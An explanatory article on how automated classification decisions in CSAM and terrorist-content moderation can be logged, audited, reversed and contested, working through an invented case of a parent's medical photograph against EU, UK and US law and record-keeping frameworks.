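# Logging, auditing and reversing automated classification decisions in safety-critical content review

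## What automated content classification decides, and what the requirements mean

Automated content classification is the use of software to sort uploaded images, videos, messages and accounts into categories such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist material or permitted content. Platforms rely on it because users upload more than people could review. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 when searching for CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of voluntary detection by five companies.

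The category matters because it can lead a platform to delete the file, close the account and send the user's details to a body that works with the police. The term "automated classification decision" covers both the category that software assigns and the action that follows. "Safety-critical content review" means checking material where an error in either direction can seriously harm a person. Four common requirements for such systems are that decisions be logged, auditable, reversible and contestable, but these terms mean little without a test that a system can fail.

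### One photograph, from upload to hash list

Suppose a parent in Germany photographs a rash on a two-year-old's groin because the paediatrician wants to see it before a video appointment. The phone copies the picture to a cloud storage account with an American company. The case is invented, but each step matches something real organisations do.

The company's software first computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and looks for it in a hash list, a shared database of codes for files that somebody has already classified as prohibited. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 or SHA-1 changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA encodes visual features, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same code. The software counts two perceptual hashes as a match when the difference between them is small enough.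 Neither kind of hash can recognise material that nobody has hashed before, so companies add other tools, according to the Tech Coalition's industry explainer *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026). Still, about 90% of the imagery that Google reported matched known material, according to *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022).

The rash photograph is new, so it matches nothing and goes on to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, which returns a score of 0.93. The company has set its threshold, the score above which the output triggers an action, at 0.90. With a threshold of 0.95, the photograph would have stayed in the album and nobody would have looked at it.

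A reviewer, an employee who checks classifications, then opens the file. Google states that people review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts on it, and the invented company does the same. The reviewer sees the photograph of a small child's genitals but not the message from the paediatrician, and confirms the flag. The invented company removes the photograph, disables the account and reports the parent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American centre that collects such reports. NCMEC passes the report to the German police.

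In the last step, the company computes a hash of the photograph and adds it to its own list, which makes the photograph "known" material. Google may do this with newly identified CSAM, and it also shares hashes with NCMEC for other providers to use. Google's *Transparency Report* counts more than 2.6 million shared so far. If a grandmother uploads the copy that the parent sent her, software can act on the hash match alone. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) describes how providers use hash databases to remove known CSAM without further verification.

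### Who takes part

The platform holds the content, picks the software, sets the threshold, takes the action and receives the first complaint, but it may not have built the classifier. Google, for instance, offers other organisations a Content Safety API that helps them put the images most likely to show abuse at the front of the review queue. The application form in Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* asks whether the applicant has manual reviews in place. If a supplier's model gives an item a score of 0.93 and the platform's threshold for action is 0.90, the supplier knows how the model produced the score, while the platform knows why it chose that threshold.

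Hotlines instead start with reports from the public. Their analysts assess the material and ask the host to remove it if it is illegal. INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, received 345,812 reports in the first quarter of 2026. Its members verified 56% as CSAM and classified more than 43,000 as not illegal, according to the European Union's Better Internet for Kids portal. For terrorist content, the nearest equivalent of the shared hash list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a consortium of technology companies.

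NCMEC is a reporting centre that receives reports from companies and passes them to police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its analysts label files by content and estimated age, escalate urgent cases and separate reports that police can use from those with too little information. They also maintain a hash list, and they review each image or video at least three times before its hash goes to companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

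Police then make their own decision under their own country's law. BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025) reports that Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) received 205,728 NCMEC tips in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law. Content can be reportable in the United States and legal elsewhere, so the remaining tips should not be read as software errors. Sweden also told the European Commission that not all the reports it receives reflect crimes under Swedish law. "Reported" and "criminal" are therefore separate classifications, and a record of one should not be treated as a record of the other.

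AI developers fill several of these roles, including supplying models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models are used in labelling, detection, review and auditing, though large platforms tend to keep them for ambiguous cases because running one on every post is slow and expensive. Developers also report what they find in their own data. Amazon's AI business sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about possible CSAM in training datasets, and none contained usable information about an offender or a victim. Google now uses classifiers to tag AI-generated CSAM in its reports to NCMEC, because sorting real from synthetic images by hand can slow the response to a child in danger. The tag is itself an automated classification, and a wrong one could presumably delay help for a real child.

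### How often a flag is wrong

A false positive is harmless content that the software classifies as prohibited, like the rash photograph. A false negative is prohibited content that it misses. Recall is the share of prohibited items that the software flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the software flags. When prohibited content is rare, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is very low.

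A hypothetical platform has 100 million uploads, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and uses a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.01%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 99,989,000 | 99,999,000 |

The classifier errs on only one harmless upload in 10,000, and still about 10,000 of its 10,950 flags are wrong. Precision is 950 / 10,950, or just under 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of prohibited uploads, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

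precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one in 100,000, the result depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 950,000 harmless uploads.

The invented share of prohibited content is, if anything, generous. Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it processed as CSAM, which would mean 270 in 100 million and would pull precision down to about 2.5%. (Microsoft can only count what it found, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.)

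Companies report much better results than this. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching flagged under the EU rules in 2024. At Yubo, a social app that looks for grooming and new CSAM, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases that software had flagged as grooming. The European Commission cites a false positive rate as low as one in 50 billion for some tools, and at that rate the base-rate problem practically disappears. The 9% shows what happens when a decent classifier, rather than a hash list, scans everything for something very rare, and is not an estimate for any real company. The company figures depend on the judgement of the companies' own staff and cover only what the software flagged.

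A platform can increase precision by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more prohibited material. If a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.001% and recall to 80%, wrong flags fall to about 1,000 and precision rises to 44%, but the number of prohibited items that get through rises from 50 to 200. The Commission is clear that the provider makes this choice, according to its service.

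Human review is the usual remedy for low precision, and it helps a great deal. But if reviewers at the original threshold correctly dismiss 99% of the wrong flags, 100 harmless uploads are still confirmed as abuse. The rash photograph is one of them, so its owner loses an account and is suspected of a grave crime against their own child, and strangers in several organisations look at an intimate picture of that child.

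A missed item, on the other hand, may show a child who is still being abused, or may keep material showing past abuse in circulation. NCMEC cites one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to it. Wrong flags also hinder child protection, because they take up the attention of the people who look for children in danger. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC faulted Discord for flagging content with adults or animal abuse as child exploitation, and Discord's reports frequently lacked a location or account information.

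### Four properties, and how to fail them

Much of the research on accountable software concentrates on explaining the model. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that this is too narrow because many errors come from the purpose chosen for the model or the way staff use it. They borrow from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They therefore call for records of the whole process, from commissioning the system to the consequences of its decisions. They also argue that accountability requires an outside forum that can question the account and impose consequences. The tests for "logged" and "auditable" build on these ideas.

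A decision is adequately logged if a competent person who never worked on the system can reconstruct it from the decision record, the stored account of that one decision, without asking the team any questions. That person should be able to establish which file the decision concerned, which version of the classifier produced the score of 0.93, what the threshold was that day, what the reviewer could see, which rule the reviewer applied, and who received a report. An entry with only a date and the words "child safety violation, account disabled" fails this test. A dump of every system event may also fail because, as Cobbe and colleagues warn, too much information can obscure a process as well as too little.

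Auditability is a stronger requirement, because someone outside the team must be able to check both the decision and the system that produced it. A system passes this test if an outsider can draw a sample, including uploads the software did not flag, and work out how often the system is wrong. It fails if the team picks the sample. If the sample contains only flagged items, the outsider can estimate precision but not recall. Records of single cases may not be enough to assess the system. In its return to the European Commission, Microsoft listed reversals connected with 34 items but said it had too little data to calculate an error rate.

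Reversal means withdrawing a decision together with its effects, while keeping the original record. A test using the rash photograph would check that the album is back, the account is open and any internal mark against the parent is gone. It would also check that the hash is off the company's list and every list that copied it, and that NCMEC and the BKA know the company has withdrawn its report. A system fails this test if it changes the label to "harmless" but can no longer restore the album. Nobody can undo some effects, such as a police search of the family home, so a decision that causes them was never fully reversible, which is a reason to add more checks before the company sends a report.

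A decision is contestable if a challenge to it reaches someone who can change it. The challenger may be the parent, through an appeal, or a reviewer who thinks the classifier is wrong. In child abuse cases, Google reviews up to two appeals, with a Google reviewer re-evaluating the second, and closes any that follow. A test would be to appeal a decision already known to be wrong, with the paediatrician's letter attached, and follow the appeal to the end. The system fails if an automatic reply closes the case or if the person who reads the letter cannot reopen the account.

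A system can easily have one of these properties without another. A company might keep a complete record of the rash photograph in a database that only its own engineers can open, so the decision is logged but no auditor can examine it. An outside auditor might prove the mistake a month after the company erased the account, when it can no longer be restored. Engineers might be able to restore everything, while the parent's appeals go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Or the appeal might succeed and the account reopen, but the hash might stay on another company's list, so that the grandmother's copy is flagged there and the same process starts again.

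## Which organisation carries which legal duty

Several laws apply to the rash photograph on its way from the phone to the police. The company that stores it must follow EU law when it closes the account and American law when it reports the parent. NCMEC works under American law, and the German police follow their own rules. Identifying each organisation's duties therefore means taking each step separately and settling the following points in order.

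1. What role does the organisation play at this step? One company can store files, run a messaging service and sell a classifier, and each activity brings different duties.
2. What is the decision, and did a person take part in it? Removing a file, closing an account, reporting a user and listing a hash are four decisions, even if one click sets off all of them. The ground matters too: a breach of the company's terms is a different finding from a suspected crime.
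3. Which countries are involved? The user's location mostly determines the rules on explanation and complaint. For a company subject to American law, the duty to report to NCMEC comes on top.

The answers show whether the organisation must record the decision, explain it, involve a human, report it to somebody or correct it.

### Storage, publication and size under the DSA

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online services deal with illegal content, applies to any company that offers its service to people in the EU. It covers hosting services, which store users' content, such as cloud storage, web hosting and social networks. A hosting service must let anyone notify it of illegal content. If it restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons that explains the restriction and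 the grounds for it. Under Article 18, it must also promptly tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

An online platform, such as a social network or video site, is a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public. On top of the hosting duties, it must run a complaint system, engage with out-of-court dispute bodies and send its statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Small companies are mostly exempt from these extra duties. A platform counts as a very large online platform if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has formally designated it as one. It must then also assess the risks its service creates for society and pay for a yearly independent audit.

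Trusted flaggers are organisations, separate from the platform, that a national regulator has recognised as expert at finding illegal content. A hotline can apply for the status. Platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority, but the platform still makes the decision and must explain it to the user. A trusted flagger must publish a report on its notices at least once a year, and the regulator can withdraw its status if too many of the notices are inaccurate.

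Whether the parent in the example can use the DSA's complaint system depends on whether the picture was stored privately or published. Only the owner can see a private album in a cloud account, so the company acts as a hosting service. It owes the parent a statement of reasons, but the complaint system does not cover the album. The system would apply if the parent had posted the same picture on a social network. An album that anyone can open through a link falls somewhere in between. People with the most private material therefore have weaker procedural rights under the DSA and must rely on data protection law for the rest.

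### When software decides alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A controller may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

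Removing one holiday photo would rarely count as a significant effect. Closing an account that holds ten years of email and photographs probably would, and naming somebody as a suspected abuser almost certainly would. But the invented company had a reviewer look at the case between the score of 0.93 and the account closure, so Article 22 probably does not apply, and the parent cannot use it to demand human review. A company can take its decisions outside Article 22 by adding human reviewers. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token sign-off is not enough, but this leaves open how much influence a reviewer must have.

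In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information, arguing that it merely supplied a number and that the lender took the decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rule on automated decisions could be avoided, because the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would usually be unable to give one.

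How far the ruling applies to the supplier of a content classifier depends first on who runs the classifier. If the cloud company runs it on its own servers, the supplier never handles the photograph and seems to have taken no decision about the parent. If the supplier scores photographs on its own servers, but only on the cloud company's instructions, it is a processor and the Article 22 duties stay with the cloud company. The ruling fits much better if the supplier, like a credit agency, compiles risk scores on users from its own data and sells them to several platforms that close accounts as a result.

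SCHUFA's score estimated how likely a person was to pay, whereas an image classifier's score estimates what a file shows. The file may lead to a named user, but the classifier has not assessed that user's behaviour. A grooming-detection tool is closer to the credit case because it assesses an account holder from their messages.

It would also be difficult to prove that a platform "draws strongly" on a classifier's output. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A platform's reviewers may likewise confirm almost every flag, but the confirmation rate alone doesn't show whether they defer to the classifier or the classifier is almost always right. *SCHUFA* seems unlikely to apply to the ordinary seller of an image classifier and quite likely to apply to a company that scores people. This is an inference from a judgment about credit,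 and a court could draw the line elsewhere.

If Article 22 does apply, the GDPR also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a formula is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests case by case.

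For the rash photograph, a useful explanation would tell the parent that software found a naked child in the image, that the score exceeded the company's threshold, and that neither the software nor the reviewer took the paediatrician's message into account. The parent would then know to send the message, which they could not learn from the 0.93 score alone.

### The British rules since February 2026

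The UK kept a copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. It also notes that the new articles are not retroactive, so the old rule still applies to an account that software closed on 4 February.

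A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If the decision is also significant, the controller must give the person affected information about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards cover decisions taken "by or on behalf of" the controller, so a platform remains responsible for them when it hires a moderation firm.

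Two remaining restrictions affect content review. A solely automated significant decision may not rest even partly on special category data, such as information about health or sex life, unless the person has explicitly consented or the controller meets a substantial public interest test together with a contractual or legal ground. A photo of a rash taken for a doctor is arguably health data, though the company could hardly know that from the image. A controller also may not rely on the "recognised legitimate interest" basis for solely automated decisions. That basis is a list of pre-approved purposes that includes detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A platform can use it to look for abuse, but not to close accounts without human involvement.

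The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what meaningful human involvement requires in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either. The ICO also wants a record of how the human took part, and advises applying the safeguards to every decision if the organisation cannot reliably tell which ones will seriously affect someone.

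By that standard, the reviewer's involvement in the rash photograph case was probably meaningful, even though the result was wrong. The company gave the reviewer the file and the power to dismiss the flag, and the paediatrician's message was never part of the data used to produce the score.

In *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, the ICO reasons that software which removes exact matches to a list compiled by humans may not be making a decision, because people already made it when they compiled the list. Perceptual hashing and classifiers go beyond exact matches and are more likely to count as making decisions. The ICO's reasoning seems right for links, which are its example, but less so for hashes that a company added after one hurried review. If matching is not a decision, the grandmother would have no decision about her copy to contest. The guidance still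 describes the old Article 22, so its account of the exceptions is out of date, though some of its examples remain useful.

The newer text is not final either. The ICO's (2026) consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May, and the earlier guidance stands until the regulator finishes the update, according to its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The statutory code of practice was also still to come that month, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

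The UK's Online Safety Act adds duties that apply whether or not a human took part in the decision. All user-to-user services, meaning services on which users encounter each other's content, must operate a complaints process. According to the ICO's summary, this must be open to users whose content was taken down as illegal and to those warned, suspended or banned on that basis. A service that uses proactive technology to meet its safety duties must describe it in its terms. The Act also requires written records of the service's risk assessments and the measures it takes to comply, but these document the system rather than individual accounts. The file on a closed account comes under data protection law, which requires any record of a violation on a user's account to be accurate and up to date, according to the summary of the ICO's position in Inside Global Tech's *ICO releases guidance on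 content moderation and data protection* (2024).

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logging and oversight, but they mostly don't apply to ordinary platforms. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to retain the logs it controls.

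Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the Act apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, credit, migration and policing, but not content moderation. The three articles therefore do not apply to a classifier that removes photographs from cloud accounts, even when the consequences for the account holder are grave.

The list covers some police uses, including assessing a person's risk of offending, profiling people during an investigation and evaluating the reliability of evidence. If the BKA used software to rank reported users by how likely they were to be abusing a child, the system would almost certainly be high-risk. Software that only sorts seized pictures into folders for an officer is harder to classify, because the Act exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Classification depends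 on the intended purpose, so a supplier could have these duties when selling a model to a police force but not when selling much the same model to a platform.

The duties are not yet in force, even for the police. They were due in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that July that an amending law, in effect from 27 July, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the police follow the EU's separate data protection directive for law enforcement, which restricts solely automated decisions with adverse legal or similarly significant effects and requires logs of who consulted or disclosed data.

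In *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, Fischman-Afori argues that the EU's DSA sets out fair procedures for the people affected, while its AI Act is closer to product liability law and does not directly address their rights. On this view, even perfect logging of a high-risk system would leave much of the procedural problem unsolved, because a log does not give those people reasons or a hearing.

### Reporting abuse, and permission to look for it

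American law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM but not to search for it. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider with actual knowledge of facts indicating such material must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible and then preserve what it reported, the law firm Traverse Legal explains in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*. The duty covers AI-generated material and can apply to an AI company that inspects prompts, uploads or generated images. The firm warns that a company may gain more knowledge of such material as it inspects more content. There is no equivalent general duty for terrorist material, so a company cannot use its CSAM procedure for every serious category.

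In the EU, the legal difficulty begins with scanning, before any report is made, because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages. A temporary exception introduced in 2021 allows webmail and messaging services to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, when lawmakers failed to agree on an extension, and returned on 31 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline. It runs until 3 April 2028. The exception does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted communications. It becomes relevant only when the parent sends the picture to the grandmother, because the parent's cloud backup is storage rather than messaging.

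The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) sets stricter conditions than any in the DSA. A provider must assess the privacy impact of its technology, consult the data protection regulator beforehand and use the least intrusive tools available. Providers already scanning without that consultation may continue for eight months, until the end of March 2027, if they started the procedure within a month of the law taking effect and cooperate with the regulator. Providers must publish their error rates and complaint outcomes, with the first report due by the end of January 2027. If a provider removes content or blocks an account, it must tell the user how to seek redress from the company, the regulator and the courts, and it must rectify the consequences of any errors without delay.

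One condition requires a human to confirm material "not previously identified" as CSAM, or a suspected case of grooming, before the provider reports it. The provider can report known material on a hash match alone. The confirmation rule applies only to reports, so a provider could still block a user's account automatically, subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. The text does not define who must have made the earlier identification. If a provider counts its own mistaken listing of the rash photograph, it can report the grandmother's message without human confirmation because of an error made about somebody else. The preamble describes databases of verified material maintained by public-interest organisations, which suggests a higher standard, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is.

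The exception that allowed voluntary detection lapsed from April to July 2026. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat reaffirmed their commitment to voluntary detection as it lapsed. The IWF argues that detection was legally uncertain during the gap but never explicitly prohibited, and fears that such uncertainty deters companies. Reports from EU-based services fell by 58% in 18 weeks during a similar period in 2020. According to the preamble to the new Regulation, however, providers can no longer rely on the GDPR for this scanning without the exception or a national law. The Regulation does not backdate the permission, so a match found in a private message in May 2026 stands on weaker legal ground than the same match in March or August. Anyone reviewing the match later needs to know the date of the scan.

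### The duties attached to the rash photograph

The table applies these laws to the photograph and its variants. It leaves out duties that arise only under national law.

| Role | Record | Explain | Involve a human | Report | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company storing a German user's album | Enough to demonstrate GDPR compliance | Statement of reasons; logic of the decision if GDPR Article 22 applies | On request, if Article 22 applies through contract or consent | To NCMEC on actual knowledge; to authorities if life or safety is at risk | Fix inaccurate data and tell recipients |
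| The same company with a UK user | As above, plus how the human took part (draft guidance) | Information about a solely automated significant decision | On request, for such a decision | To NCMEC | Keep the account record accurate |
| Social network showing the picture publicly in the EU | As the cloud company, plus statements sent to the DSA database | As the cloud company | Also when deciding complaints | As the cloud company | Also reverse the decision if a complaint is justified |
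| Messaging service carrying it to the grandmother in the EU | Yearly report on errors and complaints | Routes to redress after a removal or block | Before reporting new material or grooming | Every reasoned and verified suspicion | Rectify the consequences of errors without delay |
| Classifier supplier acting as processor | Its processing for each client | Help the client to answer | None of its own | None merely for selling a model | On the client's instructions |
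| Trusted flagger | Yearly report on its notices | Reasons in each notice to the platform | Only if its own decisions fall under Article 22 | Set by national law | Inaccurate personal data it holds |
| NCMEC | US law | US law | US law | Pass reports to police | Probably no GDPR duty; depends on the company telling it |
| BKA | Logs of access and disclosure | On request, with exceptions for investigations | For adverse solely automated decisions | Not applicable | Fix inaccurate data and tell recipients |

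The parent's legal position is weakest with NCMEC. The EU acknowledges in its Regulation that organisations of this kind may fall outside the GDPR. The GDPR requires the cloud company to pass a correction on to NCMEC, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it does not follow from this duty that NCMEC must act on the correction.

### Where the duties conflict

Explaining a decision can alert a suspect. The DSA's rule on statements of reasons has no general exception for criminal inquiries, so the cloud company must tell the parent why it closed the account even though it has just reported them. In any case, most of the warning comes from the closure itself. The company can often leave the report out of its statement, which has to explain the restriction but need not list everyone who received the data. The parent can still ask for the recipients under the GDPR,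 and national exemptions determine whether the company may refuse.

Lawmakers who have addressed this conflict directly have tended to let the authorities control the delay. The EU's regulation on terrorist content lets the authority that orders a removal forbid the service from telling the user for up to six weeks, and extend the ban for six more. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* exempts the police from having to tell a person about a solely automated decision and hear their response, if the exemption is necessary to protect an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is a sensible exchange because the suspect temporarily loses the chance to object but gets a human check without having to ask. Article 22C, which covers private companies, contains no such exception.

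A full explanation can also teach offenders how to avoid detection. *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests telling people what change in their data would have altered the result, which is harmless for a phone contract but much riskier for a CSAM classifier. The judgment allows sensitive details to be shown to a court or regulator instead. Telling the parent which facts affected the decision, without revealing the threshold or how much cropping would have changed the result, would probably satisfy both the parent's interest in an explanation and the need to prevent evasion.

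American and EU law can conflict over when a provider should report. Once a provider has actual knowledge, American law requires a report as soon as reasonably possible, while the EU's scanning rules forbid reporting a newly detected private picture until a human has confirmed it. If a classifier's score alone counted as actual knowledge, a provider could not fully comply with both. Traverse Legal treats automated detection as one way a company can gain knowledge, but a score of 0.93 on an unseen file is weak evidence when prohibited material is so rare. The practical solution is for a person to review the file quickly.

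The last conflict concerns the standard of proof. A company may ban all pictures of naked children in its terms, and the rash photograph breaks that rule whatever the parent's purpose. The EU definition of child pornography, on which the scanning Regulation relies, covers an image of a child's sexual organs only if it is "for primarily sexual purposes". A reviewer who sees the picture without the message from the paediatrician can be confident that it breaks the company's rule but can only guess whether it meets the criminal definition. To judge content illegal under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service must have reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence.

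The DSA requires the company to state whether it relies on the law or on its terms. If the company closes the account for breaking its nudity rule and then reports the same file to NCMEC as apparent CSAM, it has made two findings under different standards. Evidence that the file broke the nudity rule does not establish that it is apparent CSAM.

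## What to write in the record of a decision

If the parent appeals six months later, the cloud company must be able to distinguish its finding under the nudity rule from its finding of apparent CSAM. By then the reviewer may have left, the supplier may have replaced the classifier and the company may have rewritten the rule, so the company would have to guess at anything nobody wrote down at the time. It can record information about the system as a whole once, and should put the rest in a separate decision record for each case.

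### Records about the system

Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision process into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For each stage, they ask who may later have to account for what happened, and to whom, and use the answers to decide which records to keep.

Commissioning covers everything that brought the system into existence. The cloud company should keep a statement of what it wanted the classifier to do, its risk assessment, any resulting changes, and its contract with the supplier. An investigator could then find out whether anyone considered medical and family pictures before the launch. The contract matters because a company that buys a model can answer questions about how the model was trained only if the supplier has agreed to be audited or to share information.

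Records of model building should cover where the training images came from, who labelled them, what the developers tried and how they tested the result. Cobbe and colleagues pay particular attention to proxies, measurable features that stand in for what the developers care about. Nudity could easily become a proxy for abuse in this classifier. The rash photograph would then get a high score even if the software worked as intended. A useful test report would therefore give separate error rates for bath and medical pictures. It would also explain why the company chose a threshold of 0.90.

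The record of a decision includes the model's inputs and outputs, software versions, times, what the reviewer saw on screen, and what followed from the decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. For example, the manual may require reviewers to open every image at full size. If they approve images from thumbnails on a busy night, only a log of what they did will show it.

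For an investigation, the company should record who audited the system, what they found and what the company changed in response. It should also record what information it disclosed, to whom and on what legal basis, including its answer to the parent's request for personal data.

Recording all of this could produce an enormous archive, and the framework limits it to information that is relevant to the people who will ask for an account, accurate, proportionate to what they need, and comprehensible to them. Proportion is especially important in this field because putting the photograph in every log entry would create more copies of an intimate picture of a child, when a hash would identify the file just as well.

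System records change rarely, so the record of a single decision can refer to them by version number. An investigator who sees "Classifier 4.2.1" should be able to find the test report for that version, so the company must not overwrite the report when version 4.3 arrives. Cobbe and colleagues say their framework does not prescribe how to build a reviewable system, and they leave record formats to future guidance.

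### Ten questions for a single decision

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes what a record should contain when a disputed or uncertain assertion becomes a status that other people rely on. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to which material and with what limits. Later readers then take the status to mean more than it did. In the paper's running example, a reviewer confirms that a picture shows a naked child, and the next organisation reads "confirmed" as "confirmed abuse".

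He calls a record sufficient if it meets two conditions. What it states about the decision must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to do four things with it:

- explain why the decision-maker assigned the status;
- bound the status, meaning work out what it may and may not be relied on for;
- re-derive the decision from the same material and rule, or see exactly why that is impossible;
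- challenge it.

From these uses he derives ten questions.

| Question | Uses that need the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What did somebody assert, and who asserted it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
| 3. On what material did the decision rest? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
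| 6. What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long? | All four |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| 9. Can anyone re-derive the decision, and which parts are unrepeatable? | Re-derive |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge |

Brandes tests each question by removing it. If a record covers the other nine questions but not this one, at least one of the four uses should fail. For example, if the record of the rash photograph omits what the closure does not establish, the parent's next provider or a police officer could reasonably take it as a finding that the parent is an abuser. Brandes doesn't claim that his list is the only possible one, and he already had his own record format in mind when he wrote it.

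Most moderation systems already store some answer to questions 3, 4 and 6. The second question separates a decision from a routine event. If an uploaded file is an exact copy of one on a hash list, there may be little to decide, and an ordinary log entry could be enough if the original listing has a proper record. The rash photograph, by contrast, was in doubt because it showed nudity but nothing about its purpose.

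Question 8 concerns dependencies. The hash on the company's list is justified only while the finding about the photograph stands, so withdrawing the finding should also remove the hash. If the connection isn't recorded, removing the hash depends on someone remembering it.

### Complete, adequate, true and right

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse. *Conformance* means that the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other, which software can check. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a human reader has to judge. For example, "Violates our child safety standards" fills the field for the reason, but the parent could not respond to it.

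*Fidelity* means that the record is true. Suppose that the reviewer approved forty flags in a minute and the system wrote "examined individually" beside each one. Nothing in those records would give this away, because any check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record as for a false one of the same form. An investigator would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the review tool's own log of which files somebody opened, and preferably from a source outside the decision-maker's control. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues, who surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping. Some of them described colleagues who adjusted records or falsified them, and in one account somebody changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. (Protection against tampering helps with later changes, but does nothing about a record that was false from the start.)

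*Merits* concern whether the decision was right. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong, and Brandes regards this as the point of keeping one, since a good record of a bad decision lets somebody else find the mistake. The EU Court of Justice similarly treats inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful.

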